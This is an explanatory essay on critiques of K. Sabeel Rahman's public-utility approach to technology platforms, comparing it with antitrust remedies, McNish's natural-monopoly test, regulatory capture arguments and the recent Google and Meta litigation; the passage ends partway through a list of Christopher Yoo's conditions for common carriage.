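# Criticisms of K. Sabeel Rahman's public-utility approach to technology platforms

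## What does Rahman propose?

K. Sabeel Rahman is a professor at Cornell Law School. According to the magazine Boston Review, he served in 2022–23 as associate administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules. He argues that firms such as Google, Amazon and Facebook control infrastructure that society depends on, and that the law should govern them with tools adapted from public utility regulation. Critics object that nobody can define "infrastructure" well enough, that antitrust law would do the job better, that the industry would capture its regulators, that innovation would slow, and that requiring platforms to carry all speech would violate the First Amendment.

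### Utility law before the internet

Public utility regulation sets rules for private firms that supply essential services. These rules can include duties to serve everyone and treat them fairly, and limits on prices or lines of business. The idea dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the English jurist Lord Matthew Hale wrote that a ferry should run on time, keep its boat in order and "take a reasonable toll". Rossi and Ricks, in *Foreword to Revisiting the Public Utility* (2018), begin the American story with *Munn v. Illinois*, a Supreme Court case of the 1870s. The Court upheld Illinois's limit on the prices charged by grain elevators, the warehouses that hold grain between the farm and the market. It drew on Hale's notion that a business "affected with a public interest" needs special regulation.

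Railroads came next, in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate them and their rates as common carriers. A common carrier is a business that carries goods, people or messages for the public and must serve everyone without unfair discrimination. A railroad that charged one farmer double what it charged a neighbor for the same haul would break that duty.

Economists later added a second rationale, natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply a good or service more cheaply than two or more could. A second set of water pipes under the same street costs about as much as the first and brings in few new customers. So early twentieth-century reformers drafted state laws that gave electric and gas companies a monopoly and, in return, required them to serve customers at regulated prices. The reformers also extended utility regulation beyond natural monopolies. In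 a 2016 essay for The American Prospect, Rahman cites the historian William Novak, who noted that states and cities also treated milk, fuel and banking as utilities. Rahman builds on this wider tradition, in which public need, as well as cost structure, could justify regulation.

Beginning in the 1970s, inflation, idle capacity and high prices turned both firms and customers against the system, and the government opened airlines, trucking, railroads, telephone service, natural gas and electric power to competition in varying degrees. One criticism of the old system was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The usual example is the Civil Aeronautics Board. Adam Thierer (2015), a technology-policy analyst and critic of Rahman, recounts how the board let established airlines run a cartel, closed off new routes and drove up fares, until the Carter administration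 and its allies in Congress abolished it. The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted until 1995.

### How the proposal grew

Rahman's argument about platforms first reached a wide audience in the May/June 2015 issue of Boston Review. He began with a recent decision on net neutrality, the principle that internet service providers should not block, slow or favor particular traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reclassified broadband providers as common carriers, a step it reversed in 2017. Rahman proposed extending this reasoning to Amazon, Uber and Airbnb. David Bollier (2015), in a reply printed with the essay, quotes its central claim that these companies are not strictly monopolies, and that conventional antitrust cannot identify or address their power, because they provide a core service on which other firms and people depend. That July, Rahman's conference paper *The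 Curse of Bigness Revisited* (2015) grouped finance and the internet as "foundational" services whose providers had grown too large for markets or regulators to hold to account.

In his 2016 essay, Rahman gave antitrust a different role, describing it, public utility regulation and government-run services as complementary Progressive Era strategies. He thought some platform conduct, such as moving from a dominant position into neighboring markets, fitted antitrust concerns fairly closely. He also became more specific about platforms, suggesting that regulators might audit the algorithms behind Google's search or Uber's ride-matching and might require interoperability, the ability of rival services to connect and exchange data.

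Three law review articles followed in 2018. The longest, Rahman's *The New Utilities*, appeared in the Cardozo Law Review after circulating as a draft from June 2017. It treats giant banks, broadband providers and internet platforms as cases of one problem, private control over goods that other activity depends on, and sets out three kinds of remedy. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (Rahman, 2018), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, turns this into a general method with an explicit test for what counts as infrastructural, and applies it to cases well outside the technology industry, including the poisoned water supply of Flint, Michigan. *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018), in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, returns to platforms, mainly Google, Facebook and Amazon, and adds an account of how each kind of platform exercises its power.

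### Power as the harm

A regulator who looks only at prices will find little wrong with a free search engine or a cheap online shop. Rahman accepts that these services are popular and useful, but in *Monopoly Men* (2017), another Boston Review essay, he calls this "beside the point". He explains why by quoting Louis Brandeis, the anti-monopoly lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court: "benevolent absolutism . . . is an absolutism all the same".

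Roughly, Rahman argues that if a firm sets the terms of access to something others cannot do without, it can change those terms when it likes. The people affected have no vote in the firm and often nowhere else to go, so their livelihoods depend on its goodwill even when it behaves well. The firm can use this power to charge high prices, but also to exclude a rival, bury a supplier or rewrite the rules of public debate. Rahman calls this "infrastructural power", meaning the power a firm gains by controlling a good or service on which many others depend.

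Some of his examples don't involve prices. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, complained that Google's search algorithm ranked Yelp's pages below Google's own listings. As a competitor, Yelp had an obvious interest in complaining, but if it was right, the ranking hurt a business and gave searchers worse results. Rahman and Zephyr Teachout (2020) give a political example in *From Private Bads to Public Goods*. When Facebook changed its policy on fact-checking political advertisements, candidates and parties had to adjust at once. They judge that the announcement had more effect than any recent ruling of the Federal Election Commission, the agency with legal authority over campaign finance.

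This view of the harm explains why Rahman does not treat size as the trigger for regulation. A soft-drink company can be enormous without anyone's livelihood or vote hanging on its decisions. His test for an infrastructural good has three conditions, which the Yale article calls scale, necessity and vulnerability. The fullest wording comes from the draft of the Cardozo article, which the law professor Frank Pasquale (2017), in *Democracy Unchained*, quotes in a favorable review:

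- **Scale.** Producing or providing the good has scale effects that suggest a need for some concentration of the market. This is close to natural monopoly but looser, since a handful of firms would qualify.
- **Necessity.** The good makes possible a wide range of "downstream" activities, as electricity does for nearly everything in a household or a factory.
- **Vulnerability.** Users face exploitation or subordination if someone curtails their access.

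Credit reporting, which Rahman discusses in *Monopoly Men* after the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, shows how the conditions combine. A few companies dominate the business, and their scores strongly affect a person's economic prospects. Because the companies work for the lenders and sellers who pay for the information, a person with a wrong entry on file has little power over them.

Digital platforms raise another problem because they often look decentralized. Google does not own the web, and Amazon does not own most of the shops that sell on its site. To address this, the Georgetown article distinguishes three forms of infrastructural power, which Rahman illustrates in "The New Octopus" (2018), an essay for the magazine Logic.

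Transmission power is control over the flow of goods or data. Amazon is the main example. Its shipping and logistics system plays the role in online retail that railroads played in nineteenth-century commerce, and it can determine whether the producers who rely on it succeed or fail.

A firm has gatekeeping power when it controls access to something it does not own. Google Search and Facebook's News Feed are the standard examples. A publisher can lose its readers overnight when the ranking changes, and readers see a selection designed to hold their attention. Rahman adds that such rankings could sway elections, and in the 2016 essay he cites a study in which reordered results shifted up to 20 percent of undecided voters. The study concerns the possible effect of a manipulated ranking and is not evidence that Google or Facebook has tilted a vote.

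Scoring power comes from rating people or firms when others act on the rating. Rahman's own examples are mostly from outside the big platforms: software that screens job applicants, risk scores that judges consult when deciding bail, and the credit-rating agencies that rated bad mortgage securities "AAA" before 2008. Uber's driver ratings also fit, since a driver with a low average can lose access to the app.

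### The remedies, applied to Amazon

Rahman's first remedy is the firewall, a rule that keeps a firm's infrastructure business apart from its other businesses. The best-known precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. The second remedy is public obligations, both negative (no discrimination or unfair differences in price) and positive (affordable service for people whom the market has passed over). The third is public options, services that government offers alongside private ones. Chattanooga's city-owned electric utility, for instance, sells broadband in competition with private providers. Franklin Roosevelt similarly supported public power companies because their prices would give people a yardstick for judging the private ones.

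These remedies require very different things of the state. Obligations need an agency to monitor compliance year after year, an approach Rahman calls "managerial". In "The New Octopus", he admits that industry is likely to stay several steps ahead of the regulator and that the approach depends on regulators' skill and independence. He is therefore drawn to "structural" limits, which change what a firm is able or tempted to do. These include firewalls, public options, limits on the data that firms may collect, a tax on data collection and, in the 2020 paper with Teachout, a ban on targeted advertising.

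Rahman still supports oversight, provided that it becomes more democratic. The agencies he imagines would audit the firms' systems, give the public some part in the process, and hire people trained in data, law, ethics and sociology. In his 2015 reply to critics, he had already separated the public utility "ethos", which he wanted to revive, from the utility "model" of expert agencies, which he was willing to give up.

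For example, a small company might sell kitchen scales through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon runs the shop, ranks the search results, offers to store and deliver the scales, and sees exactly how well they sell. Rahman worries, citing "some studies", that Amazon uses this information to identify successful products and displaces them with its own versions at prices the original sellers cannot match.

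A firewall would remove the motive by letting Amazon run the marketplace but barring it from competing there against the sellers who depend on it. How much Amazon would have to give up depends on the wording. In "The New Octopus" the ban covers goods that Amazon itself produces, so it would have to stop selling its own-brand scales there. *Monopoly Men* says more broadly that Amazon should not sell "its own goods" on the platform, which could also cover the products it buys from other manufacturers and resells, a far larger business.

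Even behind a firewall, Amazon could still raise the scale-maker's fees, drop its listing without explanation or sell its place in the results to a rival. Public obligations address this remaining power. Amazon would have to admit sellers on equal terms, charge them fairly and rank their products without hidden favoritism. "Search neutrality", which Rahman proposed for information platforms, would add standards for removing listings and bar Amazon from presenting paid placement as a neutral result. An agency would need access to the ranking system to check compliance with any of these rules. An interoperability rule would also require Amazon to open its technical interfaces to outside services. The positive obligations are harder to apply to retail; affordable delivery to remote addresses is perhaps the nearest equivalent of the old duty to run a telephone line to every farm.

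A public option would not directly require anything of Amazon. *Monopoly Men* does not name a government rival to Amazon and concedes that a public alternative is "not always feasible or desirable". If one followed the Chattanooga model, it would be a basic, publicly run marketplace open to any lawful seller at published fees. The scale-maker could move there if Amazon's terms became too harsh, and Amazon would have to set its terms knowing that.

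## Which platforms count as infrastructure, and would antitrust law work better?

Rahman's three conditions for infrastructure (scale, necessity and vulnerability) have no thresholds. A supermarket chain has economies of scale, feeds nearby households and can ruin a small supplier by dropping its products. Rahman would probably exclude it because most shoppers can drive to another store. But someone drafting a statute would have to set a maximum distance to that other store, and a company facing duties of fair access would have good reason to contest that limit in court.

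Two writers raised versions of this problem in 2015, replying to Rahman directly. In Boston Review, the sociologist Juliet Schor accepts that sharing-economy platforms such as Uber and Airbnb benefit from network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. She also accepts that some of them matter to the public, ride-hailing more than pet-sitting. But the classic utilities needed enormous capital, whereas Uber's drivers own the cars and the company's own capital is mostly software, whose cost Schor calls "trivial" next to that of a railway or power plant. Since the drivers produce most of the value, she argues, users could own the platform themselves, and there would be less monopoly profit for a regulator to worry about.

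Schor limits this argument to sharing platforms, and it would be much weaker for Google, which owns many data centers. Even in Uber's market, a drivers' cooperative could commission a cheap app and still have no riders, because riders go where the drivers already are. Schor would let workers carry their ratings from one platform to another, which would help, though someone would probably have to force Uber to release them.

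In Boston Review, Mike Konczal, who writes on economic policy, questions the legal category of public utilities. He quotes a 1927 dissent in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the notion of a business "clothed with a public interest" was "little more than a fiction". Holmes thought legislatures could regulate ordinary businesses too. Konczal worries that the language of utilities distracts from the reason for regulating, which is to protect people vulnerable to corporate power. He prefers public options and worker ownership. For example, cities might allow only driver-owned firms to offer ride-hailing, with companies like Uber supplying the software.

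A city could do that without deciding whether ride-hailing is infrastructure, so Konczal's approach depends less on how infrastructure is defined. Duties such as equal access still require a definition, because a legislature has to say which companies owe them.

### The case for antitrust

Herbert Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) makes the fullest argument for relying on antitrust instead. Hovenkamp, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, opposes broad platform regulation in general and does not set out to answer Rahman. In a footnote, he credits Rahman and other writers with limiting their claims about "winner-take-all" markets, which have room for only one seller, to markets with indirect network effects. A ride service has such effects when it becomes more valuable to riders because more drivers have joined.

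Hovenkamp first objects that the big platforms have too little in common. Regulators of airlines, electricity or telephones dealt with firms that used similar technology and had similar relationships with their customers. Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google are all very large, and much of their technology is digital, but they sell different things to different people using different inputs. Hovenkamp would accept rules for particular activities, such as advertising or the use of personal information, but thinks antitrust law should govern the core of the business, because a court examines one firm and one practice at a time.

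This is a good argument against a single code for "Big Tech", but a weaker one against Rahman, who also distinguishes kinds of platform power and would apply different remedies to each. A duty not to discriminate can apply to both railroads and telephone companies, even though they are different businesses.

Hovenkamp also thinks that competition can survive in most platform markets, partly because of multi-homing, the use of several competing platforms at once. Few people carry two phones, but riders can install both Uber and Lyft for free and take whichever car is nearer or cheaper. Another reason is product differentiation. There are separate dating sites for older adults, evangelical Christians and cat lovers, although network effects alone would lead everyone to a single site. Match Group had about two-thirds of the market in 2019, yet it kept Tinder, OkCupid and Match as separate services.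 Hovenkamp reasons that an owner would have merged them if the market were a natural monopoly.

Google Search is the hard case because anyone can switch search engines in seconds, yet Google had around 90 percent of searches worldwide in 2020. Hovenkamp allows that search may be a natural monopoly, but points to the billions of dollars that Google pays Apple each year to be the default search engine on iPhones. Google would seem to have little reason to pay if it would have the monopoly anyway.

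That inference seems too quick. Hovenkamp himself notes that firms may compete to become the natural monopolist, and a firm in that position might pay a lot to stay there. The evidence on defaults is also mixed. Microsoft's Bing is the default on Windows computers, yet Hovenkamp estimates that as many as 90 percent of their buyers reject it for Google. But the European Commission found that making a search engine the only one preinstalled doubled or tripled its traffic.

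### Injunctions and shared networks

Hovenkamp still wants judges to act against specific abuses by the platforms, and he complains of an "antienforcement bias" in antitrust since the late twentieth century. He usually favors a tailored injunction, a court order aimed at one harmful practice. If Google ties its search engine to Android phones, a court can order a menu that lets each buyer choose a search engine, as happened in Europe after a 2018 decision. If Google pays Apple to make its search engine the default, a court can stop the payments. Selling off Google Search might achieve less, because the new owner could keep paying Apple.

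Hovenkamp cites an antitrust success from college football. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down the college athletic association's limit on how many televised games each team could play. The Court left the association intact, and the number of televised games soon rose from 89 a year to more than 200.

Hovenkamp prefers interoperability as a way to deal with network effects. If three incompatible telephone companies have 500, 300 and 200 subscribers, connecting them gives every subscriber a network of 1,000, and the largest company loses the advantage of its size. The companies then have to compete on price and quality. Similarly, if a court made Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp, he would give all three access to the shared data, subject to each user's right to block it.

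Hovenkamp rejects the firewall that Rahman wants for Amazon, calling forced separation "egregious and harmful overkill". He argues that house brands mainly hurt large sellers with high margins, such as Duracell and Samsonite, and that shoppers gain from the lower prices. A ban on competing with its own merchants might also lead Amazon to drop the merchant and keep the product for itself, which would be worse for the small maker of kitchen scales than competing with Amazon. But Hovenkamp concedes that there appears to be no study of who loses to the house brands, and that Amazon may be copying and underselling some small sellers. He proposes handing Amazon's main commercial decisions to a board that includes independent merchants. Antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors more strictly than one firm's choice, so courts could then police favoritism that they cannot reach now.

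An order to stop doing something may need little supervision, but an order to deal with rivals has to specify what the firm must share and on what terms, and the parties will come back to court when they disagree. Hovenkamp acknowledges that the court would then "effectively become a regulator". The choice between Hovenkamp and Rahman is therefore largely about who regulates and whether someone must first prove a violation.

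### A narrower test

Tyler McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, thinks both camps have neglected the best available test. The article, which the Vermont Law Review posted in January 2026, names Rahman among the scholars who revived the spirit of public utility law but dropped natural monopoly as its target. McNish argues that this leaves no way to decide which firms to exclude. If Google must share its index of the web, for example, it is unclear why Tesla should not have to share the chassis of its electric cars, since both firms spent heavily on something useful to rivals.

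Antitrust law has trouble with the same question. It punishes anticompetitive conduct, and a firm that controls a natural monopoly can dominate without any. McNish admits, however, that the textbook definition will not do either. Writing software costs a lot and copying it costs almost nothing, so nearly every program would count as a natural monopoly, video games included. McNish therefore revises Hovenkamp's analysis into a test with five criteria, and an asset must meet all of them:

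1. Its economies of scale never run out, either because average cost keeps falling or because of network effects that interoperability and multi-homing do not offset.
2. Competing versions would differ little from one another.
3. The owner could split it off from the parts of the business that face competition.
4. It has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough that a passing lead is an unlikely explanation.
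5. Regulating it would serve a compelling social purpose, which for McNish almost always means more than lower prices.

The test applies to an asset or a service, never to a whole company. An electric utility's wires may be a natural monopoly while its power plants are not.

Google's web index, the database of pages that its search engine uses, is a strong candidate for infrastructure on several criteria. McNish cites estimates of about 45 billion pages for Google and 7 billion for Bing, whose index reportedly required a $4.5 billion investment. Web crawlers also impose costs on the sites they visit, so many large sites block all but a few. A new search engine has to send visitors to these sites before they will admit its crawler, but it cannot send visitors until it has crawled the sites. Indexes are also much alike, and McNish thinks access to information is an important enough purpose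 to qualify.

Separation and tenure are less certain. Engineers would have to determine whether Google could run the index apart from the search engine without making both worse. Google has led for many years, but McNish notes that artificial intelligence "fundamentally altered" the search market while the article was in press. McNish therefore treats the index as a strong candidate but does not decide whether it qualifies.

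The search index readily meets Rahman's conditions for infrastructure. Indexing has strong scale effects, a vast range of activity depends on people finding pages, and a publisher that vanishes from the index can lose much of its audience. Rahman's concern about gatekeeping is mostly about ranking, though, so he would also impose duties on the ranking itself. McNish thinks ranking should stay competitive because search engines can differ in their algorithms, layout and advertising. McNish would open the index to several search engines and let users abandon a biased one. If the new search engines attracted real audiences, this would avoid much of the argument over what a neutral ranking is. But if nearly everyone stayed with Google, a publisher at the bottom of its results would be no better off.

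The two tests disagree more sharply over ride-hailing. McNish rules it out at the start because drivers and riders can switch between Uber and Lyft, so the two apps work more or less as one network. Rahman's original essay included Uber, and under his looser idea of scale, a market with a handful of firms can still qualify. A driver with a car loan and a falling rating is plainly vulnerable. People need rides to reach jobs and hospitals, but they can also use buses, taxis and private cars, so necessity is the weakest part of the case for including ride-hailing.

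McNish's argument is more persuasive for riders, who need only one decent alternative. But using both Uber and Lyft does little to protect drivers if both companies pay badly and remove people without explanation. That seems to me a reason for labor rules covering both companies, which a legislature could pass without calling either one a utility.

### Why Rahman wants the wider category

Rahman deliberately dropped natural monopoly as a requirement for infrastructure. He wrote that infrastructure "can be conceptualized in much broader terms" because he is concerned with dependence, and costs that fall with scale are only one source of it. For example, four credit bureaus with the same careless policy could harm a person as much as one could.

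That breadth creates the uncertainty that McNish describes, and Rahman has not resolved it. In 2020 he and Zephyr Teachout wrote that one of the questions needing further work was which parts of the technology conglomerates should count as public utilities. McNish's test is narrower, but it would not lead to lighter regulation. McNish would place a qualifying asset in a separate utility with regulated charges, overseen by a specialist commission. This is closer to the traditional model than much of what Rahman proposes.

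Rahman and Teachout reject the choice that Hovenkamp offers. They support both break-ups and utility rules, which they call complementary. Splitting Facebook from Instagram would leave two companies that depend on targeted advertising, each with an incentive to track its users, hold their attention and promote whatever provokes them. They therefore propose banning targeted advertising on essential platforms. To suggest that fees could replace it, they divide Facebook's annual revenue of about $55 billion by its 2.2 billion users and get $25 per user. They admit that the real calculation is more complicated. An average across rich and poor countries is a poor guide to what any particular user would have to pay, or how many would leave.

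McNish expects competition to achieve some of this, with rival services offering fewer advertisements or a paid subscription. Rahman and Teachout expect firms that sell advertising to compete for attention. Their view seems more plausible while the services are free. But it supports banning targeted advertising by all firms at least as well as it supports a special rule for infrastructure, and a general ban would not require a definition of infrastructure.

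### Google and Meta in court

In September 2025 the federal court in the Google search case ordered Google to share certain search index data with competitors. McNish welcomes the order as an interoperability mandate, and the order resembles the data pooling Hovenkamp had suggested for search. So antitrust law can produce a remedy much like utility regulation without a new statute or a definition of infrastructure.

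The antitrust case against Google over search has been slow. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and the case is still on appeal. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the finding that it illegally monopolized search, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants a tougher remedy and has asked the court to reverse the part of the trial judge's decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

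Meanwhile, the trial court has to carry out its order. Google has told the court that enforcers are demanding more than the court intended, a dispute covered in Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. This is the supervision problem that Hovenkamp described. Opening the search index also would not directly change how Google ranks publishers or tracks users, so even a complete government victory would leave much of Rahman's complaint unaddressed.

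By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case against Meta. It had challenged the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing Meta of monopolizing "personal social networking services". In November 2025, after a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta is not a monopoly and dismissed the case. The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the appeals court to revive the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

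Meta's defense on appeal rests partly on how people now use its apps. By Meta's own figures, reported in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), posts by friends make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's. If users mostly watch videos by strangers, TikTok and YouTube are plausible substitutes. That supports Hovenkamp's claim that social media is not winner-take-all and weakens any argument that an ordinary user has no alternative. A candidate whose voters are on Facebook is in a different position, since TikTok's existence does not help reach them there. If competition did push Meta toward strangers' videos, it changed the feed without replacing the advertising model, much as Rahman and Teachout would have predicted.

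Federal enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead. A Virginia judge ordered Google to open up its advertising placement technology but refused to split the business, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports. The Google orders give some support to Hovenkamp, who prefers access to separation. Rahman's firewalls would probably need an act of Congress.

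AI models are a newer candidate for either test. The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies. The idea is easy to understand, since training a leading model is very expensive and a developer can spread that expense over millions of users. But by late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling leading models, Chinese developers were offering capable ones for download, and the price of a given level of performance was falling fast. Many customers can use several models at once. On that evidence AI models fail McNish's test, at least on multi-homing and tenure. They come closer to meeting Rahman's, since so much other work is starting to depend on them, but a customer who can move to a rival is not yet very vulnerable. Customers could become more vulnerable if they build their products around one model, or if the number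 of serious developers shrinks.

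## Would regulators be captured and innovation slowed?

In Boston Review, Adam Thierer objects to Rahman's approach because regulated industries have repeatedly turned rules meant for the public into "private interest privilege". His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board and its airline cartel, and he stresses that many of the people who got rid of the board were liberals. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter appointed to oversee the board's reform, was a lifelong Democrat who had documented the faults of utility regulation in a two-volume study. Senator Edward Kennedy and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also backed the reform.

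Thierer also doubts that platforms stay dominant long enough to need a regulator. AOL seemed unbeatable in the late 1990s, as did MySpace and BlackBerry in the mid-2000s. Utility rules might have helped such companies survive longer, whereas antitrust gives competitors time to overtake them before any legal intervention.

Events since 2015 have only partly supported this second argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook led their markets then and still do, although AI has unsettled search. The airline example is stronger, but it depends on a power that Rahman did not propose for platforms. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, so an airline with friends on the board could keep its rivals out. An agency that could only order Amazon to treat its sellers equally would not have that power.

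The economist Dean Baker (2015), writing from the left, also called capture a real problem. He pointed out that Comcast pays close attention to the FCC, while the general public mostly doesn't. He doubted that Amazon had much power over shoppers, who could buy their books elsewhere if it raised prices by 10 or 15 percent. He saw little chance of progressives getting the government to set Amazon's prices if they were too weak to make it collect the same sales tax as a corner grocery.

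Baker wanted to enforce existing laws first. Amazon would collect sales tax, Uber would follow minimum-wage and insurance rules, and Airbnb would obey fire codes and laws against discrimination. Cities could then try running their own taxi fleets and lodging services, which is close to Rahman's public option. Amazon now collects sales tax in every state that has one and is no longer the marginally profitable company Baker described. Equal taxation removed an unfair advantage but gave sellers no more say over Amazon's terms.

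Juliet Schor prefers user-owned platforms, which would leave less private power for an agency to supervise. In Boston Review, she argues that drivers and hosts could do most of what a platform's founders and investors do for them, and could insure one another once the market was large enough. She admits that user ownership would not end the conflict between providers and customers or stop providers from undercutting each other. She would address the undercutting with rules for the whole market, such as a minimum wage.

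### The ethos and the model

In his reply in Boston Review, Rahman conceded that Schor, Thierer and Baker were "all correct to criticize the New Deal technocratic state". He agreed that it had displaced democracy, was prone to capture and relied too heavily on insulated experts.

Rahman wanted to keep the "ethos" behind the "model". The ethos is a way of diagnosing a problem by asking who controls an essential service and who can hold them to account, as well as what the service costs. He traces it to reformers such as Louis Brandeis and the philosopher John Dewey, who saw agencies as a way for citizens to confront monopolists. In Rahman's account, the faith in experts came later, with the New Deal. He accepted that the ethos "doesn't provide a blueprint for intervention".

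Rahman drew on the respondents' suggestions for remedies. Governments could make it easier for new firms to enter ride-hailing, as a first step toward cooperatives. Cities could adopt Mike Konczal's idea of licensing only worker-owned firms. Regulators could impose fiduciary duties, requiring platforms to act in the interests of their drivers or hosts. The same labor and consumer standards could apply online and offline, or the public could take over an industry. Rahman was drawn to cooperatives but insisted they would not spread without legal support.

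This answers the capture objection only in part. Nearly all of Rahman's substitutes for the expert commission need some public body to run them, and an industry could capture that body too. The licensing idea is the most vulnerable to capture. A city office that decides which ride-hailing firms may operate has the same kind of power over entry that the Civil Aeronautics Board had, and the first cooperative to get a license would have good reason to oppose a second. Rahman also wanted to make entry easier, but he did not explain how a city could do that while also licensing firms.

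The reply also left legislators with much less to enact, because Thierer had attacked a particular kind of institution and Rahman responded by defending a concern about private power that most of his critics on the left already shared. He partly reversed this in his 2018 Yale article, which again lists regulatory oversight alongside firewalls and public options, on the condition that it be "constituted in more democratically-accountable ways". The case for oversight then depends largely on whether anyone can build such an agency.

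### Designing an agency that resists capture

*Fighting Power with Power*, by the political theorist Samuel Bagg (2020), builds on Rahman's book about financial regulation and offers some design rules, but it does not discuss platforms in particular. Bagg thinks capture is more likely when officials have wide discretion and when firms have many openings to influence them, and that powerful firms are more dangerous to begin with. An agency that tries to fine-tune a market has all of these problems, because it needs detailed information that often only the industry can supply, and its staff tend to adopt the industry's outlook.

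Bagg therefore prefers simple, public rules and an openly adversarial relationship between the agency and the firms. A ban on Amazon's own-brand goods would be such a rule, since anyone could search the site for violations. But to enforce a duty to rank products fairly, the agency would have to understand a ranking system that Amazon's engineers know far better. This makes the capture objection much stronger against Rahman's public obligations than against his firewalls.

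But firewalls can erode. Rossi and Ricks describe work by the law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy on the New Deal's banking rules, which limited banks' rates, territories and activities. Those limits weakened over time, partly because regulators allowed it. Krishnamurthy also gives a reason to doubt that protecting incumbents is always harmful. The rules sheltered banks from competition, but American banking was remarkably stable while they lasted, perhaps because secure profits encouraged banks to take fewer risks. The timing alone does not prove this explanation, and stability matters more in a bank than in a search engine.

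Some decisions will need judgment however simple the rules are. Bagg would have the government support organized opposition to these decisions, for instance by placing dissenters on the agency's staff or paying the costs of outsiders who challenge it successfully. He also proposes citizen oversight juries, chosen by lot. A jury would hear the agency defend a decision against its opponents, then approve it, reject it or send it elsewhere for review. Lobbyists would find it hard to cultivate jurors in advance because nobody would know who would be chosen.

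Bagg is less hopeful than Rahman about citizen control. He argues that most people know little about politics, and that powerful groups influence which questions reach them and how the media present those questions. These groups also tend to take over forums meant for public participation. Bagg would therefore give his juries the narrower job of catching favoritism in specific cases. He also expects powerful firms to learn how to manipulate whatever rules an agency adopts, so he would help ordinary people organize outside the agency as well.

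### Price regulation and overinvestment

Economists have a separate complaint, which would hold even if every regulator were honest. Traditional utility regulation lets a company recover its operating costs and earn a set return on its capital. In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this gives the company a reason to use too much capital.

For example, suppose a regulator allows an electric company to earn 8 percent a year on its capital, though investors would accept 6 percent. The company can fix a weak part of its network by paying a repair crew $5 million a year or by buying $100 million of automated equipment. Leaving aside wear and tear, the equipment costs $6 million a year to finance, so the crew is cheaper. But the company only recovers what it spends on wages, while on the equipment it collects $8 million a year from customers, pays its investors $6 million and keeps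 $2 million. So it buys the equipment, and its customers pay $3 million a year more than they would have paid for the crew.

The company's extra profit is the gap between the two rates multiplied by its capital:

(8% − 6%) × $100 million = $2 million a year

Another $100 million of equipment would bring in another $2 million if customers paid enough to cover the allowed return. If the regulator set the return at 6 percent, the incentive would disappear. At 5 percent, the company would avoid even useful investment. Regulators must estimate what investors require, and they risk shortages if they guess too low.

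The Averch-Johnson effect depends on a rule that ties profit to capital. Firewalls, public options and bans on targeted advertising have no such rule, so they would not cause it. The effect is a bigger problem for Tyler McNish's plan to put a natural monopoly, such as a web index, into a separate utility with regulated charges. If the charges were based on capital costs, the utility could profit from buying more servers than it needed. The law professor Richard Markovits, whose account of the effect Rossi and Ricks summarize, concludes that public ownership is sometimes better than regulating a private firm's prices, which gives some support to Rahman's public options.

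Rahman cannot avoid prices entirely, though. The public obligations he proposes include affordable service, and in *From Private Bads to Public Goods* he and Zephyr Teachout list "fair pricing" among the traditional duties of a utility. Their proposed ban on targeted advertising would not set a price, but if Facebook charged a subscription to replace the lost revenue, someone would have to decide whether poorer users could afford it.

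### When equal treatment needs a price

In *Common Carriage's Domain*, the law professor Christopher Yoo (2018) argues that a duty not to discriminate usually doesn't let regulators avoid setting prices, because a company that competes with its own customers can charge everyone the same high price. Yoo was writing about broadband, but his argument is easy to apply to Amazon.

Suppose a set of kitchen scales sells for $30 and costs $20 to make, whether Amazon or an independent company makes it. Amazon charges every seller, including its own house-brand division, a fee of $12 per sale. The independent company loses $2 on each sale and stops selling the scales. The house-brand division also shows a loss of $2, but Amazon's marketplace collects the $12, so Amazon as a whole makes $10. The fee drives the rival out even though both sellers pay the same amount. Amazon might prefer to charge $9 and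 keep both products on sale, but the equal-treatment rule would not require it to.

Yoo notes that a regulator could ban a company from competing with its customers. He thinks this would often hurt consumers, citing research that firms usually combine such businesses for efficiency. This ban is essentially Rahman's firewall, which doesn't require anyone to set a fee. But a legislature that also wanted to stop Amazon from overcharging independent sellers would need a price rule.

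Net neutrality had the same problem. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 rules, said the rules did not involve rate regulation. But Yoo points out that Wheeler later told the Senate that removing the agency's power to review rates after the fact would "gut" them.

Equal-treatment rules can also help companies collude. If companies must publish their prices and charge every customer the same, each can see what the others charge, and none can offer a secret discount. This gives Thierer a better argument than the airline example, because it doesn't depend on the agency being corrupt or controlling who enters the market. It applies more to ride-hailing or cloud computing, where a few firms compete, than to a search engine with no close rival.

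Yoo draws on the history of common carriage to identify five conditions under which it works best:

1. **The product is a commodity.** After regulators capped cable television rates, prices fell, but so did the number and quality of channels. Studies that adjusted for quality found that customers were paying more.
2. **The product connects to others in simple ways.** When the FCC required AT&T to connect rival long-distance companies to its local lines, AT&T found many small ways to hamper them.
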